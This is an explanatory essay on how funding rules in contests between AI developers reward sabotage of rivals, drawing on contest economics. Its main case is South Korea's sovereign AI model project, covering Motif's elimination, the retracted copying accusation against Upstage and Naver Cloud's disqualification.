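| Rule | Does nothing | C gains 2 points | B loses 2 points |
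|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per point | $74m | $76m | $74m |
| $80 million for every model with at least 75 points | nothing | $80m | nothing |
| $80 million for each of the top two | nothing | $80m | $80m |

If the sponsor funds the top two, C's developer gains as much from lowering B's score as from improving C. Under the other two rules, lowering B's score gains the developer nothing, though a threshold can still encourage gambling and training for the test.

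The obvious target for C's developer is B, which holds the last funded place. To pass A instead, C's developer would have to lower A's score by more than 6 points. B's developer has a similar interest in keeping C's score low.

Sponsors like to fund a fixed number of places because they know the bill in advance, which here is always $160 million. Paying by the point would cost $289 million, and the threshold would cost $320 million if C and D also reached it. A sponsor could instead divide a fixed $160 million in proportion to the scores, but C would again gain from harming B. If B lost 2 points, C's share would rise by about $0.3 million, compared with $0.8 million if C improved by 2 points. The $0.3 million is tiny next to the $80 million at stake when only the top two are funded.

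### What economists know about sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, examined the same problem inside firms. When pay depends on how workers compare with one another, a worker can get ahead by making a colleague do worse. Lazear concluded that smaller pay differences reduce this behaviour, so some levelling of pay is efficient even though better workers may resent it.

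Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey the research that followed. They define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. In a simplified form of their model, a contestant expects to receive

L + pG − c

where L is what a loser gets, G is the extra reward for winning, p is the contestant's chance of winning, and c is what it spends on effort and sabotage, including any expected punishment. Sabotage pays if it raises pG by more than it raises c. If a funded place is worth $80 million, an attack that raises a developer's chance of getting one by 5 percentage points is worth $4 million.

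A smaller prize or a heavier punishment makes the attack less attractive. But if a contestant can't improve its chance of winning by harming a rival, as when a model takes a fixed test, even an enormous prize gives it no reason to try.

Sport provides some of the best evidence, because referees record the offences. In 1995, Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three and kept the reward for a draw at one. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, one study found that after the change, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders, and committed more fouls. Another compared the seasons before and after it and found that teams in the lead became more likely to have a player sent off. Other things may have changed between the two seasons, but both results fit the theory that a larger prize encourages sabotage as well as effort.

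A judo rule change reduced the penalty for sabotage while the prize stayed the same. Fighters at the 2009 world championships could commit one defensive offence without a penalty, and they committed more offences than fighters had at the 2007 championships.

Microsoft once paid office workers by rank. Managers compared employees with one another, the best received bonuses and promotions, and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an engineer who reported open sabotage of other people's work, and describe employees who withheld information from colleagues. These employees depended on one another to do their jobs, so they had plenty of opportunities to harm each other's work.

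Lazear's other suggestion was to keep rivals physically apart, which separate scoring does thoroughly for models during a test. Unlike smaller prizes, separation doesn't weaken the incentive to work hard. In laboratory experiments, organisers chose larger differences between prizes when contestants could not sabotage each other.

### South Korea's contest for computing power

South Korea has run a contest of this kind among AI developers since June 2025. Its sovereign AI foundation model project aims for Korean models that perform about 95% as well as the world's best. The government started with five teams. It gives them computing power and eliminates some of them at each stage.

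In both rounds so far, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of outside experts for 35 and users for 25. In January 2026, LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, while the five teams averaged 79.7. The government had planned to eliminate one team but removed two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then held an extra selection to fill the empty place, and the startup Motif Technologies won.

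The four teams competed again in August. 세계일보's *과기정통부, ‘독파모’ 2차 세부 점수 공개…종합 SKT 1위* gives the ministry's figures, from which the users' marks for the top three can be worked out:

| Team | Artificial Analysis index (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
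| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best result on the international index and the worst on everything else. It finished 3.2 points behind LG and lost its place.

The government also made the remaining places more valuable. The Korea Times reported that support would rise from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of the year to about 1,000 in the second. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) puts the budget for leasing them at about 40 billion won per team, or roughly $30 million. Those 3.2 points therefore determined whether a team received about 40 billion won or nothing. If the government had divided the same 120 billion won among all four teams in proportion to their total scores, Motif would have received about 28.7 billion and LG about 30.1 billion.

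But a serious drawback of an equal or proportional split is that each team would have had only about 750 chips, and training a large model takes a great many at once. A government that wants one or two very strong models has good reason to concentrate its support, even if that gives the teams a stronger incentive to harm each other.

### Motif's objection

Motif formally objected in August. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The ministry divided these scores by four to give marks out of 25, which shrank Motif's lead over LG from 16 points to 4. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif asked for the detailed scores and the reasoning behind them, but said it was not trying to get back into the contest.

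The way index scores were converted into marks decided who was eliminated. A common alternative gives the best entrant full marks and scales the others in proportion. Motif would then have received 25 marks for the index, Upstage 19.7, SK Telecom 18.6 and LG 16.5. With all other marks unchanged, Motif would have come third with 78.9 points and LG last with 77.7.

But that method, which would have saved Motif, would also have linked the teams' scores and given Motif's rivals another reason to want it to fail. If Motif had scored 40 on the index instead of 47, LG's mark would have risen from 16.5 to 19.4 without any improvement in LG's model. Under the ministry's formula, LG's mark depends only on LG's own result.

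The marks from users, who were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public, mattered just as much. If users had given Motif the same mark as Upstage, the next lowest team, Motif would have finished with 69.8 points and beaten LG. Motif asked whether the users had known which company made each model, since a famous name might have influenced them. It also questioned how LG, with the lowest index score, could have received the experts' highest mark.

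The ministry replied that the project was meant to produce models people would use, and that it had agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand. It published all the totals, but rejected the objection on 10 September. *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026) reports that the notice gave no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

Negotiating the criteria with the teams gives each one a chance to argue for weights that help its own model and hurt a rival's. LG, for instance, would gain from a smaller weight for the index, and Motif would have gained from a larger one. There is no evidence that any team used the talks to harm another.

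In this contest, 60 of the 100 points came from people's judgements. A rumour about a company can't change its model's answers on a benchmark, but it could lower the marks that experts and users give. It could also lead officials to ask whether the company is eligible.

### The accusation against Upstage

Eligibility became the main issue a few days before the first evaluation. The rules required each team to train its model from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage had built its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko was the head of Sionic AI, a startup that had failed to win a place in the project.

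Ko had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small group of numbers that rescale the signals inside a model. In some parts of the models, their cosine similarity was 96.8%. This measure treats two lists of numbers, x and y, as arrows and checks how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and stay positive, so the lists point in roughly the same direction even in unrelated models. This makes a result of 96.8% less damning than it sounds. If both lists average 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of s, their similarity is about 1/(1 + s²). A standard deviation of 0.18 therefore gives a similarity of about 97%.

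Upstage answered the next day with a public meeting, streamed live on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented records from the model's training and versions saved at different stages. Upstage also used a measure that first subtracts each list's average, so that unrelated lists score close to zero. KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage found no shared pattern this way. A statistics professor at Korea University agreed that cosine similarity alone could not establish copying.

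Ko apologised on 3 January. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he said he had gone public before checking his claim further because the model was of national importance and he wanted to alert people quickly.

Sionic AI had nothing obvious to gain from Upstage's disqualification. The government planned to eliminate one team, so the other four would have benefited directly. Later that month, however, the ministry let everyone who had originally applied compete for the empty place. If the government does the same in future contests, unsuccessful applicants will have a reason to look for faults in the teams that were chosen.

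### Naver Cloud's disqualification

Naver Cloud lost its place over the same rule. Its model used open-source encoders, which turn video and sound into a form the rest of the model can process. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the licences allowed this, but that the project required Naver to retrain the encoders from newly initialised weights and it had not done so. The Korea Herald describes the breach more broadly, as fine-tuning existing foreign models. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to apply for the open place.

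The disqualification took away Naver's rank and computing power without changing any of its model's answers. A benchmark measures how well a model performs, and a model with borrowed parts may perform very well. Someone has to inspect the weights and training records to find out where the parts came from.

### Harm or useful scrutiny?

Upstage had good reason to regard the accusation as harmful. It was preparing to go public, and a claim of copying could have frightened investors and made the company lose its place. Kim said that presenting false information as fact seriously damaged the work of both the company and the government. Ko could have sent his analysis to Upstage or the ministry first. Even a false accusation that stands for only three days can do lasting damage if it comes just before an evaluation.

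Others saw the episode as useful. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said open and rigorous checking makes innovation stronger, and thanked both Kim and Ko. The public was paying for models trained from scratch, so it had an interest in knowing whether they were. Ko made a specific claim under his own name, so Upstage could answer it with evidence. The Naver case shows that concerns about borrowed parts could be justified.

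Chowdhury and Gürtler allow for both views. One of their examples of sabotage is an advertising campaign in which the soup maker Progresso pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained the flavour enhancer MSG. Campbell's American soup sales fell by 4% to 5%. They also argue that exposing a politician's lies can count as sabotage and still benefit society, because voters learn something and other politicians have less reason to lie.

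The accuser's motive is therefore a poor test of whether an accusation is useful. A rival may be the only person with both the skill and the incentive to find a real fault. Better tests are whether the claim is true and whether the accuser seriously tried to check it. By those tests, Ko's claim was harmful, although the public inspection it led to was valuable. The ministry could get much of the same benefit by examining every team's training records before anyone makes an accusation. Its expert panel examined such records in January.

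A second dispute, in August, was harder to settle. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) quoted unnamed employees of participating companies who suspected Motif of preparing its model for particular benchmarks. An American data company, AfterQuery, had announced that it was the only data partner for Motif's model. Motif replied that the partnership was meant to improve the model's abilities as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

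One critic suggested that Motif publish its scores from before and after the partnership. The request was reasonable, though a higher score afterwards could also mean the model had really improved. The critics could not win a place by attacking Motif, which had already lost its own and said it would not return, but they did have an interest in defending a result that had favoured them. They also risked much less than Ko. In laboratory contests, the threat of retaliation discourages sabotage only if the victims know who is responsible.

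### A final round with an uncertain prize

The project has no final winners yet. In early October the plan was to choose two of the three remaining teams by the end of 2026, but The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) gives February 2027 as the new date. LG is still preparing its model for that round. In November it released an interim version that, by its own analysis, performed over 70% better across 24 benchmarks than its July model.

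With three teams and two places, each team needs only to avoid coming last. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants usually target the strongest rival when there is one winner, but have reason to target the weakest when there is one loser. By the published totals, LG was the weakest of the three in August, though only 0.9 points behind Upstage. Keeping the totals secret would have made it harder to choose a target, but also harder for Motif, or anyone else, to check the government's decision.

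It is now unclear how much the winners will receive. The government says it will keep supporting the two winners, but it may change the amount and form of that support. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion over sovereign model project* reports that the rules allow the government to suspend support altogether. The government is also considering incentives for winners that join a separate programme to build a more advanced model. It has proposed 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for that programme.

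조 and 민 (2026), in *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까*, describe a stigma attached to eliminated companies and sharp falls in their share prices. Both effects lower L in the formula and widen the gap between winning and losing. Support for eliminated teams would narrow that gap. Several experts recommended such support in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, mainly so that the country would not waste the teams' work. One of them also proposed using the international index as a pass mark or giving it a limited weight, so that Korean developers would not spend public money climbing a foreign leaderboard. A pass mark would also stop any team from gaining when a rival's index score falls.

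For the new programme, officials are considering a jointly owned company in which several developers would build one model. The government would invest in it and share in the returns. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to match the government's investment with private money. A partner that sabotaged another would damage its own investment. But companies would still have to compete for places, and startups fear that the large firms, which have more capital, would take most of them.
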